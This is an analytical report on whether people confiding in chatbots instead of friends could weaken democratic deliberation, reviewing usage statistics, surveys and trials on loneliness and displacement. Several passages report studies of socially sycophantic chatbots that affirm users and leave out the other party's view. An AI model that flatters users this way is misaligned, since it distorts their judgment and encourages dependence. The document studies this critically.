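# Mass Use of AI for Personal Conversation and Its Effects on Democratic Deliberation

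## The worry stated as an argument, and the terms it uses

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude generate replies to what users type or say. Companies market many of them for work and study, but people also use them to talk about their own lives, such as a bad week, a quarrel or a hard decision. OpenAI's internal documents classify about 15% of ChatGPT conversations as life questions, nearly half of them about trouble in relationships, according to InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. People once took these problems to a friend, a relative, a priest or a therapist, or kept them to themselves. Several writers now argue that the change could harm democracy as well as the individuals concerned, because citizens learn to reason with one another partly through private conversation.

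An ordinary case illustrates the worry. A woman has quarrelled with her brother over their father, who can no longer live safely alone. The brother wants to sell the house and pay for a care home. She wants their father to stay where he is, with the two of them taking turns to stay overnight. One evening, still angry, she types the whole story into a chatbot instead of ringing a friend.

The friend might have been no help, but she might have known the brother and pointed out that he has small children and lives an hour away. She might have asked why the house matters so much when the father complains of being lonely in it, and the woman would have needed a reason that could convince someone else. Eventually the friend would have wanted to talk about her own troubles, and the woman would have had to listen. Nobody would call this conversation politics, but a parliament that decides who pays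 for the care of the old faces a larger version of the same question, and citizens who argue about it need much the same abilities.

A chatbot can do part of the friend's work. It will set out the brother's side or press the user for reasons if she asks, but otherwise it may leave him out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that chatbots inclined to agree with the user mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often than chatbots without that tendency. A chatbot also has no troubles of its own for the user to listen to, and talking to it may leave her less inclined to talk to anyone else. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. Those who used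 the affirming one felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough.

The worry is older than the current systems. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people relate to computers, argues that democracy depends on friction, that virtual life removes it, and that people easily lose the skill of listening to those who disagree with them. The lawyer de Alencar (2025) argues in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life* that AI companions may weaken a person's capacity to deal with real difference. Leo XIV (2026), in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, warns that people who replace relationships with AI systems surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" and lose the chance to meet others who differ from them, which damages both the social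 and the political fabric.

These three sources state a concern but don't test the links they rely on. De Alencar also overstates one link when she writes that a companion never contradicts its user. Ibrahim and colleagues changed a chatbot's instructions so that it questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. Companies and users choose how much a chatbot contradicts people.

### The six premises

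*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) sorts the possible harms into harm to the user, harm to the user's relationships with other people, and harm to society. Getting from a private harm to a public one takes several steps, which the statements above tend to run together. Set out separately, they are these:

1. Much emotional and reflective talk moves from people to AI.
2. This talk takes the place of conversation with people, where it might have added to it.
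3. People acquire the skills of taking another's perspective and of disagreeing well by practising on other people, and they need continued practice to keep them.
4. Collective deliberation draws on those skills, and on everyday talk itself.
5. Conversation with AI does not supply equivalent practice.
6. The individual losses add up across a society, and they do not correct themselves.

If all six hold, a society in which the shift became general would reason together less well than it does now.

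An argument with six premises is easy to overrate, because each premise can look plausible while the whole remains doubtful. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to conclude that the chance of all six being true is about 26%. The premises are probably not independent, and most are matters of degree, so this figure is only a caution. But it shows why evidence for one step, such as evidence that millions of people confide in chatbots, supports the conclusion only weakly.

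The argument can also work without premise 3. According to premise 4, deliberation draws on everyday talk as well as on social skills. Even if adults keep those skills whatever they do, so that premise 3 is false for them, the woman and her friend would still not have had their conversation. The friend would not have heard what caring for an old man involves, and the woman would not have heard how it looks from outside the family. If many such conversations are lost across a country, fewer experiences and objections pass between citizens. A critic who shows only that the skills last has therefore not answered the whole argument.

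Most of the premises are empirical. Usage records and surveys help measure how much talk has moved to AI. Trials and studies that follow the same people over time can test whether talking to AI displaces human talk, and psychologists can investigate how people gain and lose social skills. The claim that losses accumulate is also empirical, but it is harder to check because it is a forecast.

Premises 4 and 5 are partly normative. What deliberation draws on depends on one's view of good deliberation and of how much of it a democracy should expect from ordinary citizens. Whether AI conversation gives "equivalent" practice depends on which features of human conversation matter. A chatbot might serve as well as a friend for learning to reconstruct an opponent's reasons, and an experiment could settle whether it does. But test scores can't establish equivalence if part of the aim is to answer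 to a particular person, who can take offence and whom one will meet again next week.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to state the empirical half of premise 5. They compare deliberative abilities to muscles, which grow with exercise and weaken without it, and borrow a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if the human ability survives when the tool is gone, as mental arithmetic does after training on an abacus, and competitive if the ability has degraded. For the woman and her brother, the test is whether, after a year of talking such quarrels through with a chatbot, she is better or worse at having one without it. Hardly anyone has run such tests, and Chwalisz and colleagues say that for many tools they have to infer the likely answer. The muscle comparison states premise 3 clearly but is not evidence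 for it. One early result points the other way. In a further study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming chatbot did not reduce perspective-taking in conflicts compared with a neutral one, though a single conversation is a weak test of a claim about habits.

### Terms

*Emotional and reflective talk* is conversation in which a person works through feelings, conflicts, values or life decisions rather than getting a task done. Some of it happens with *companion chatbots*, AI systems that people build or use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* also counts systems by their use as well as their design, since a person can make a companion of a product intended for something else. The rest of this talk happens with *general-purpose assistants* such as ChatGPT or Claude, which people use mostly for tasks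 and sometimes for personal talk. *Social sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to affirm the user's actions, outlook and self-image more than other people would.

*Substitution* means that AI conversation replaces conversation with people that would otherwise have happened. *Supplementation* means that it adds to human conversation without reducing it. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened without the AI, which surveys seldom capture. Ingham (2026) reports in *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend* that one in six British adults have picked a chatbot's advice over a friend's, citing research by the greeting-card company thortful. Even if this commercial poll is accurate, people who preferred the chatbot's advice may also have asked the friend.

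*Perspective-taking* means imagining what another person thinks, feels or wants, while *perspective-getting* means learning it by asking and listening. The difference matters for the democratic ideal of respect. In *Deliberative Democracy*, an introduction to the field, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) trace that ideal to what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "an effort at identification", the attempt to see the world from the other person's point of view. Black feminist theorists objected that nobody can fully identify with a life very different from their own, and that respect therefore requires asking people to describe their own experience. A chatbot can help the woman imagine her brother's reasons, but finding out what they are requires asking him.

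*Disagreement skills* are the ability to state a disagreement, listen to the reply, stay in the relationship, and revise a view when there is reason to. *Cross-cutting talk* is political conversation between people who hold different views.

*Deliberation* means exchanging and weighing reasons with others about what they should decide or accept together. The term is neutral here. Bächtiger and colleagues keep their definition minimal so that it can include bad deliberation, and they count stories and expressions of feeling among the considerations that people may properly offer. *Everyday talk* is informal conversation among ordinary people, including private talk that bears on matters of common concern. It often does not sound deliberative. The National Issues Forums Institute's *Deliberation Every Day* describes how people complain or look for someone to blame, and how they may begin with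 a story about something that troubled them and only later reach the question of what to do. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge includes such talk in the *deliberative system*, which is all the places where a society deliberates, from kitchens and workplaces to media and parliaments, considered as a whole. GovLoop's *Book Club Week 5*, a summary of her essay on the subject, quotes her example of "the arms of a best friend", where a person can say the harshest things and rework them into something fit for a wider audience. The woman's angry evening might serve that purpose.

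### Replacement, mediation and information

People often mix up three uses of AI when they argue about its effects on democracy. In *replacement*, an AI takes the place of a human listener, as when the woman talks to the chatbot instead of to her friend. The six premises concern this use.

In *mediation*, an AI acts as a go-between for people who are still dealing with each other. The woman and her brother might each describe their position to a system that drafts a plan both could live with. InternetUA mentions a couple who turn to ChatGPT during arguments to discuss their problems more calmly. Among larger, public systems, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026) names vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with opposing views might jointly endorse. Supporters of such systems usually attach conditions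 to their support. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should complement human judgment and preserve reflection, mutual justification and the chance that discussion changes what people want.

*Information* means using AI to learn about candidates, policies or events. In this case, the woman asks what each party proposes to do about the cost of care homes. The dangers are error, bias and covert persuasion, which would exist even if nobody confided in AI.

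Findings about one of these uses do not carry over to another. Results from a mediation system that helps strangers find common ground are little evidence about people who have stopped confiding in their friends, because the system's users still confront one another's views. A perfectly accurate source of political facts would not give anyone practice in listening. The uses do overlap in one respect, because a mediator can take over so much of the work that it replaces the encounter between people. Chwalisz and colleagues give the example of organisers who feed the transcript of a citizens' meeting to a language model and hand the group a summary of its own discussion. Practitioners described the effect as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

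### What healthy deliberation means

The conclusion of the argument is that deliberation gets worse, so it needs a standard that somebody could check. Four criteria will serve:

- Citizens can state the other side's reasons, in terms that the other side would accept as fair.
- They meet and talk with people who disagree with them.
- They sometimes change their minds, and do so because of reasons.
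- They accept losing a vote.

Researchers can roughly measure each of these. They can ask people to write down their opponents' best arguments and have the opponents grade them. They can ask people whom they talk to and what those people think, record opinions before and after a discussion, and observe whether the losers of an election treat the winners as entitled to govern.

Agreement is deliberately left off the list. Chwalisz and colleagues require deliberation to end in a shared decision, which suits a citizens' assembly that has to produce recommendations. The standard set by Bächtiger and colleagues fits a whole society better. They say discussion should produce agreement where possible and otherwise clarify the conflict before a vote. They cite research in which people who moved further from their opponents during a well-run discussion learned as much as those who moved closer. Changing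 one's mind is not good in itself either, since a person can yield to a bad argument or to pressure.

### Real conversation as the baseline

One objection to this argument is that human conversation is often nothing like the one at the friend's kitchen table. Bächtiger and colleagues, who defend deliberative democracy, themselves set out much of the evidence against it. In one study of American citizen groups, most participants gave short, unelaborated statements of their views and did not engage in give and take. People who feel strongly about an issue find arguments for their own side more convincing even when they try to be objective. Groups of like-minded people often talk one another into more extreme positions. Class, race and gender affect who takes part in discussion even on juries, whose members have a duty to deliberate.

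Defenders reply that good conditions change the outcome. In a Finnish experiment, groups made up entirely of people hostile to immigration became less hostile on average when they talked under a facilitator and deliberative rules. This result answers the critics of citizens' assemblies, but it is a much weaker defense of private conversation, which has no facilitator and in which people mostly choose their own company. The woman's friend might have said that the brother had always been selfish, and sent her back to the quarrel angrier.

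Testing premise 5 therefore means comparing the AI conversation with the particular human conversation it displaces, including that conversation's faults. A chatbot that mentions the brother's children gives better practice than a friend who only takes sides, but worse practice than a friend who argues back. If a person would otherwise have told nobody, the chatbot displaces no human conversation, so premise 2 fails in that case and the question of equivalent practice doesn't arise.

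## How much emotional and reflective talk now goes to AI

Premise 1 is that much emotional and reflective talk moves from people to AI. Published figures range from about 2% to more than 70%, mainly because they measure different things. Some give the share of messages to chatbots that are personal, while others give the share of people who have ever used an AI for personal conversation. The premise concerns what share of a person's conversations about worries, quarrels and decisions takes place with a chatbot.

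These measures can differ widely for one person. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother sends a chatbot 100 messages in a month, 98 about work and recipes and two about the quarrel. Only 2% of her messages are personal. If a poll asks whether she has ever taken a personal problem to an AI, she will answer yes. If she talked to nobody else that month about anything that troubled her, all of her confiding went to AI.

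### The share of messages

The largest body of evidence comes from OpenAI's own records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages from consumer accounts into 24 topics, with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. They checked the model's labels against human judgments on a separate set of chats. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Games and role-play added 0.4%, according to a summary by the United Nations University. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80%.

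OpenAI's researchers called the personal share of ChatGPT use "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, and contrasted it with other research that had named therapy as a core use of chatbots. One ranking that put therapy and companionship first was based on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora. A count of posts will favour the more striking uses, because people seldom post about asking for a recipe. The personal share seems to be similarly small for Anthropic's Claude. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 analysis as evidence that social conversation is a small fraction of what people do with general-purpose assistants.

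The 1.9% probably undercounts emotional and reflective talk, because several neighbouring topics on OpenAI's published list would also include some of it. If the woman asks how to bring up the care home without starting another row, the classifier may file her message under how-to advice. A request for a draft of a text to her brother probably goes under personal writing, and a question about sleeping badly since the quarrel could count as health and self-care. Nobody has published an estimate of the true share.

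In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 11% of messages count as "expressing", which means that the user neither asks for information nor requests a task. This label is too broad to measure emotional and reflective talk, because it includes thank-yous and jokes. It also misses some of that talk, since a plea for advice about a marriage counts as "asking".

The internal OpenAI documents in the Ukrainian news report mentioned earlier suggest a higher figure than 1.9%, with relationship problems alone making up roughly 7% of conversations. Some of the gap may reflect growth in this use, and some may come from a broader definition. Counting conversations instead of messages can also change the share. If someone sends one message about a quarrel in one chat and thirty about a spreadsheet in another, half of her conversations are personal but only about 3% of her messages are.

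More recent data do not settle which explanation is right. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks use up to September 2026, but only by high-level topic. According to its documentation, relationships and reflection now share a category, "self-expression", with greetings, chitchat, games and role-play, so the series has no figure directly comparable to the 1.9%. Personal use has grown in the loosest sense, which covers anything unrelated to work, including questions about dinner. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages declined steadily from July 2024 through December 2025.

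### What 1.9% comes to in a week

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to a passage from the OpenAI study that National Review quotes. The number of personal messages follows directly:

18 billion × 0.019 = 342 million personal messages a week

342 million ÷ 700 million users ≈ 0.49 per user per week

People sent ChatGPT about 49 million messages a day on relationships and personal reflection. The average user sent one such message every two weeks, out of about 26 messages a week on all subjects. People can quote the total to alarm an audience or the average to reassure it.

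The average also doesn't show how the messages are distributed among users. Everyone might send about the same number. Or 5% of users, 35 million people, might send all of them, at about ten a week each. Or 1% of users, 7 million people, might send half of them, at about 24 a week each, while the other 693 million send about one a month each. OpenAI's totals fit all three cases equally well. If the messages are spread evenly, AI plays a very small part in everyone's confiding, whereas if 1% of users send half of them, several million people confide in AI most days and hardly anyone else has changed their habits.

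In a rare study that reports both measures for one group, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day with it. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they collected, but about four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at some point (only 20.2% said they never had). UNU concludes from the 1.9% figure that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool and not as a friend. The share of messages can't establish that, but the conclusion may well be right, since 84.4% of the participants in Zhao's study named productivity as their most frequent purpose.

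The totals have grown since 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. At the 2025 rate of use and personal share, a billion users would send about 490 million personal messages a week, or about half a message each. That average may have risen too, because people tend to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

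Some of the heaviest users are missing from these figures. OpenAI's published series excludes accounts with a declared age under 18 and doesn't cover companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika, where personal talk is probably a much larger share of the traffic. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives some idea of what heavy use is like. The researchers narrowed 895,600 Reddit posts to 3,930 that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers. The posters described comfort and a chance to rehearse hard conversations, but also companions that had replaced people, and guilt and grief that persisted even though they knew the companion was artificial. Because the researchers searched for such accounts, favouring posts that combined words for attachment with words for distress or social trouble, their collection shows that this kind of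 use exists but not how common it is.

KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports on a study by The Rithm Project in which a 24-year-old man went back to AI after a break because people had tired of hearing him complain. He "didn't want to keep burdening people about the same issue". A consultant on the study said that feeling like a burden drives risky use more than isolation does. If he is right, counting people's friends will not identify the heavy users, since someone can have plenty of friends but have stopped confiding in them.

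### The share of people

Surveys give much higher figures than message counts, and their results conflict. In the largest recent survey, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, according to SecurityLab's *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (2026), a Russian news report. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes the results in more detail.

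*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in the United States, covers adults. It is based on interviews with 4,268 American internet users that the polling firm YouGov conducted in May 2026. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) covers more than 1,000 teenagers, and The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025) reports the main figures from that study. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation.

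| Source | People surveyed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Gault | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | Asked AI for advice | 68% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes | 27% |
| Common Sense Media, in The Express Tribune | Teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | More than 70% |
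| Common Sense Media, in The Express Tribune | Teenagers | Used one for friendship or romantic talk | About a third |
| Young Life, in Crossmap News | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Have an AI companion | More than a third |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. "Advice" can mean advice about a divorce or about running shoes, so Gallup's 68% is an upper limit on personal advice and probably far above the true share. "Companion" can refer to a product or to a purpose. Common Sense Media asked about a type of product, so a teenager who tried Character.AI once out of curiosity counts toward its 70%. Gallup asked about a purpose and got less than half that figure. Gault describes the same 33% in two ways, writing in one place that they "had an AI companion" and in another that they used AI as one. Having a companion suggests a lasting relationship, while using AI as a companion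 might happen only once.

The Elon survey uses the broadest definition. Its list of social uses includes discussing feelings, seeking company when lonely and even amusing oneself, and it labels everyone it counts an "AI companion user". The woman with the brother would be counted, but if Gallup asked her whether she used AI as a companion, she would probably say no. She might also deny having sought "emotional support", because that evening she wanted to hear that she was right.

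The shares are much smaller when the questions are more specific. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 31% of the companion users in the Elon survey had used AI to explore a major family issue, such as whether to have children or where to live. That is about 8% of all online American adults (0.31 × 0.27). The 11% of companion users who had explored how to vote are about 3% of online adults. Family decisions like these are much closer to the subject of premise 1 than amusement is, and 8% is still a great many people, though it includes everyone who has ever used AI this way, even once.

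### Differences by country and age

Young people's use of AI varies widely by country. Gault reports that about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily for any purpose, against almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. Nearly half of those in the three English-speaking countries had used it at most a few times in the past month. Opinions of AI companions varied even more. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles who had one. Different expectations of chatbots may explain part of this gap, and Gallup's researchers advise caution in comparing such ratings with ratings of human friends.

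Young people probably confide in AI more than older people do. Elon found a lower figure for adults than Gallup found for people under 23, even though Elon used a looser definition, but the two surveys covered different countries. Younger teenagers trust AI companions significantly more than older teenagers do, according to a Common Sense Media finding cited by CHC, a children's mental-health organisation. *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a Digital Wellness Lab survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers, reports that boys and daily users use AI in more personal and emotional ways. These patterns may not predict how the whole population will behave, since OpenAI's data show that people over 35 are sending a growing share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country.

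### Why the surveys do not show that talk has moved

Most of these surveys do not distinguish a teenager who tells only a chatbot about a break-up from one who also tells three friends. Gallup's researchers say their results "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships". News reports are often less careful. The Express Tribune's headline says teenagers use AI "in place of real interaction", but the figure it refers to counts all those who use AI for friendship or romantic talk, including any who also talk to people.

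Survey questions that compare AI with people come closer to measuring this, but the answers are easy to read too much into. In Young Life's survey, most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Nearly everyone could say the same of a best friend or a diary, so the finding doesn't show that these young people find AI easier to confide in than people in general.

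The reassuring figures have the same weakness, since they don't measure how much young people tell their friends. CHC also reports that 80% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey put real friendships first. Vek's *Исследование: реальная дружба важнее онлайн-общения для молодёжи* (2026), another Russian report, says that 93% of respondents in Gallup's survey had a close friend they saw in person, and only 4% had close online ties without such a friend. These figures make it unlikely that AI has left large numbers of young people friendless, but people can keep their friends and still tell them less.

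### What would count as mass substitution

The argument depends on ordinary people now telling AI a sizeable part of what they used to tell one another. A reasonable threshold would be that a typical adult takes to AI at least a quarter of the personal matters she would otherwise have discussed with someone. The fraction is arbitrary, but a much lower one would hardly change how much practice people get in dealing with others.

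OpenAI's totals allow a rough estimate of how close current use comes to this. If a personal conversation takes ten messages from the user, 342 million messages make about 34 million conversations a week, or an average of one per user every 20 weeks. If the same user also has one such conversation a week with another person, AI accounts for 1 in 21 of the user's personal conversations, or about 5%. Quadrupling the number of AI conversations, to allow for growth and for personal talk classified under other topics, raises the share to about one in six.

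Both assumptions could be wrong. If someone talks to a friend about her life only once a month, AI's share of her personal conversation would be much higher. But the estimate covers only ChatGPT's users, who were about a tenth of the world's adults in July 2025. It also counts every AI conversation as replacing one with a friend, though some would not have happened with anyone. For the average user, then, AI's share looks well below a quarter, and it is probably even lower for the typical user because a few heavy users pull the average up.

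A heavy user who sends 24 personal messages a week has two or three AI conversations for every one with a person, so most of her confiding already goes to AI. Premise 1 may therefore be true of several million people but false of the population as a whole. It is closer to being true of young people in countries with high use, but how close is unknown because Gallup's figures don't include the frequency of personal conversations.

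A better study would follow the same people for a year or more and ask them every few weeks what had troubled them and whom they had talked to about it, including chatbots. Companies could add accurate counts of use without exposing what anyone wrote. In an Anthropic pilot, outside researchers studied the use of Claude without access to raw conversations and were free to publish results inconvenient for the company. Company records alone would not be enough, because they don't cover the conversations people have, or no longer have, with each other.

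## Whether talking to AI replaces talking to people

Premise 2 is that talking to AI replaces talking to people. Researchers can't test this with usage records, so they have studied people's social lives. Some gave people a chatbot to talk to every day, some took AI away from people who used it regularly, and others surveyed users repeatedly over a year.

Most of these studies measure loneliness, the feeling of having less connection than one wants, which is a poor substitute for measuring conversation. A chatbot might make someone less lonely and therefore less likely to call a friend. It might also leave them as lonely as before without reducing how much they talk to other people. Counts of human contact are better evidence, but only a few studies include them. None of the studies below counted how often people talked to each other about their worries, quarrels and decisions.

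### Displacement, supplementation and compensation

According to the displacement hypothesis, AI use reduces contact with people, either by taking up time or by doing something that a friend or relative used to do. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her brother might tell a chatbot about it instead of calling a friend.

According to the supplementation hypothesis, people who confide in AI still talk to their friends, perhaps with a clearer idea of what they want to say. Zhao and colleagues describe a version that concerns tasks more than conversation, in which AI may speed up people's work and leave them more time for each other.

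The compensation hypothesis is about who turns to AI in the first place. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, describe it as the idea that people with few social ties look elsewhere for connection. It is compatible with either of the other hypotheses, since an isolated person who starts using a chatbot may afterwards see more people, fewer or the same number. But it can easily be mistaken for displacement. If lonely people are the ones who take up chatbots, heavy users will have less human contact than light users even if chatbots never replaced a conversation with a person.

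| Hypothesis | When people start using AI | When people stop | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | They see others less | They see others more | AI use rises, then contact falls |
| Supplementation | They see others as much or more | They see others as much or less | AI use rises and contact holds or rises |
| Compensation alone | No change | No change | Contact falls, then AI use rises |

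Researchers had a similar dispute about the home internet. *Internet Paradox* (1998), by the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues, studied families in their first year or two online. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families and became lonelier. In the follow-up, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), those effects had largely faded, probably partly because more people's friends and relatives had come online, so using the internet increasingly meant talking to them. Early findings about AI may fade too, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because someone talking to a chatbot isn't talking to another person. Kraut also co-authored three of the newer studies discussed here.

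### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot should make the groups alike at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They analysed the 155 who finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers satisfaction with friends, family and community. They also did not differ in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

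On days 7 and 14, the Replika users did express a stronger wish than the word-game players for someone to talk to, for support or for company, averaging about 1.9 against about 1.5 on a five-point scale. The gap had disappeared by day 21. The earlier difference might mean that the chatbot made people keener to see others, or that it increased their need for company without meeting it, but neither reading suggests that ten minutes of Replika satisfied that need.

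This trial could have missed a good deal of displacement, though it is often taken as reassurance. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average). The choice of comparison matters even more, because the people playing word games also spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen. If Replika displaces human contact only by using up time, Wordle displaces just as much, and the two groups will look the same. The trial therefore tested whether a companion chatbot affects people's social lives in some way that a word game does not.

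The participants also seem to have differed from people who choose to use AI companions on their own. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike gave it more credit for improving their relationships, but they did not score differently on the social health scale. People's own accounts of how a chatbot has affected their social lives may therefore be unreliable.

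*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot ...?* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a person directly. In the trial, 296 first-semester university students did one of three things every day for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing.

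Sam expressed more empathy than the fellow students did, but the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it, which they can't do with a chatbot. The researchers decided who talked to whom, so the trial can't show whether students with a chatbot would choose to talk to people less. It does give an idea of what they would lose if they did. If even a stranger's texts help in a way that a very supportive chatbot can't, talking to a chatbot instead of a friend is a real loss.

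*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) reports the more favourable result that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Both findings can be true. Li and colleagues accept that brief conversations with a chatbot bring immediate relief, but they tested whether daily use has a lasting effect. A person who gets relief each evening but is no less lonely after two weeks may keep going back to the chatbot.

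Guingrich and Graziano also summarise two earlier trials. In one, by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversation for five weeks and reported that they increasingly liked spending time with others. This fits supplementation, though they may not have sought out company more often. In the other, a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end they were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The researchers randomly varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so the changes might have happened anyway, for instance because of the time of year.

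Participants in Fang's trial who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less. However, they chose for themselves how long to talk, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. The associations were also very small, with coefficients no larger than about 0.06. Press reports and later papers have nonetheless given results like these a lot of attention.

### Studies that followed users over time

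Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, long enough to track changes that trials of a few weeks can't. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The questions covered using chatbots for advice on life decisions, regular social conversation and companionship, which together come close to emotional and reflective talk. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot in this way during the previous four months. The average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

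People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, as compensation predicts. The influence also seemed to run the other way, because when people's chatbot use rose, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey. However, Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, poor connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

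The evidence for compensation is firmer than the evidence for displacement because it held up on both measures. A stable measure may change too slowly to show a small loss within four months, but a broad measure of connection should show a decline if chatbots were displacing friendships on a large scale. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

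In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to invented characters. They surveyed the users only once, although the study is sometimes grouped with the long-term studies. Users with smaller networks of friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and were more willing to disclose personal matters. Both results support compensation, but only weakly. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people with partners, the opposite of what compensation would suggest.

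Users who sought companionship also reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. In Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), Diyi Yang, whose lab the researchers worked in, says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A single survey can't establish that chatbots made users lonelier, because it has no earlier measurement to compare with, and users may have been just as lonely before they started. The Stanford article also raises the possibility that people with small networks turn to AI companions, see others even less and become lonelier still. Testing this would require surveying the same people more than once.

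For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person. Users one standard deviation above the average in engagement spent, on average, 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, depending on whether the researchers measured engagement by companionship use, disclosure or intensity of use.

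The researchers interpret this as support for displacement. But they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so the coefficients compare different people at the same moment and don't show whether anyone's contact fell as their engagement grew. People who took up Character.AI because they had moved to a new city and knew nobody there would produce the same pattern. Even if the whole association were displacement, engagement would account for only 2% to 3% of the variation in how much time people spent with others.

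The sample had also changed. Most of those who dropped out had left Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who started with higher well-being and those who used chatbots most intensively were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no statistical adjustment can show what happened to the heavy users who didn't return.

The follow-up gives stronger evidence about how use develops. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. So some people who start using a chatbot for entertainment later confide in it.

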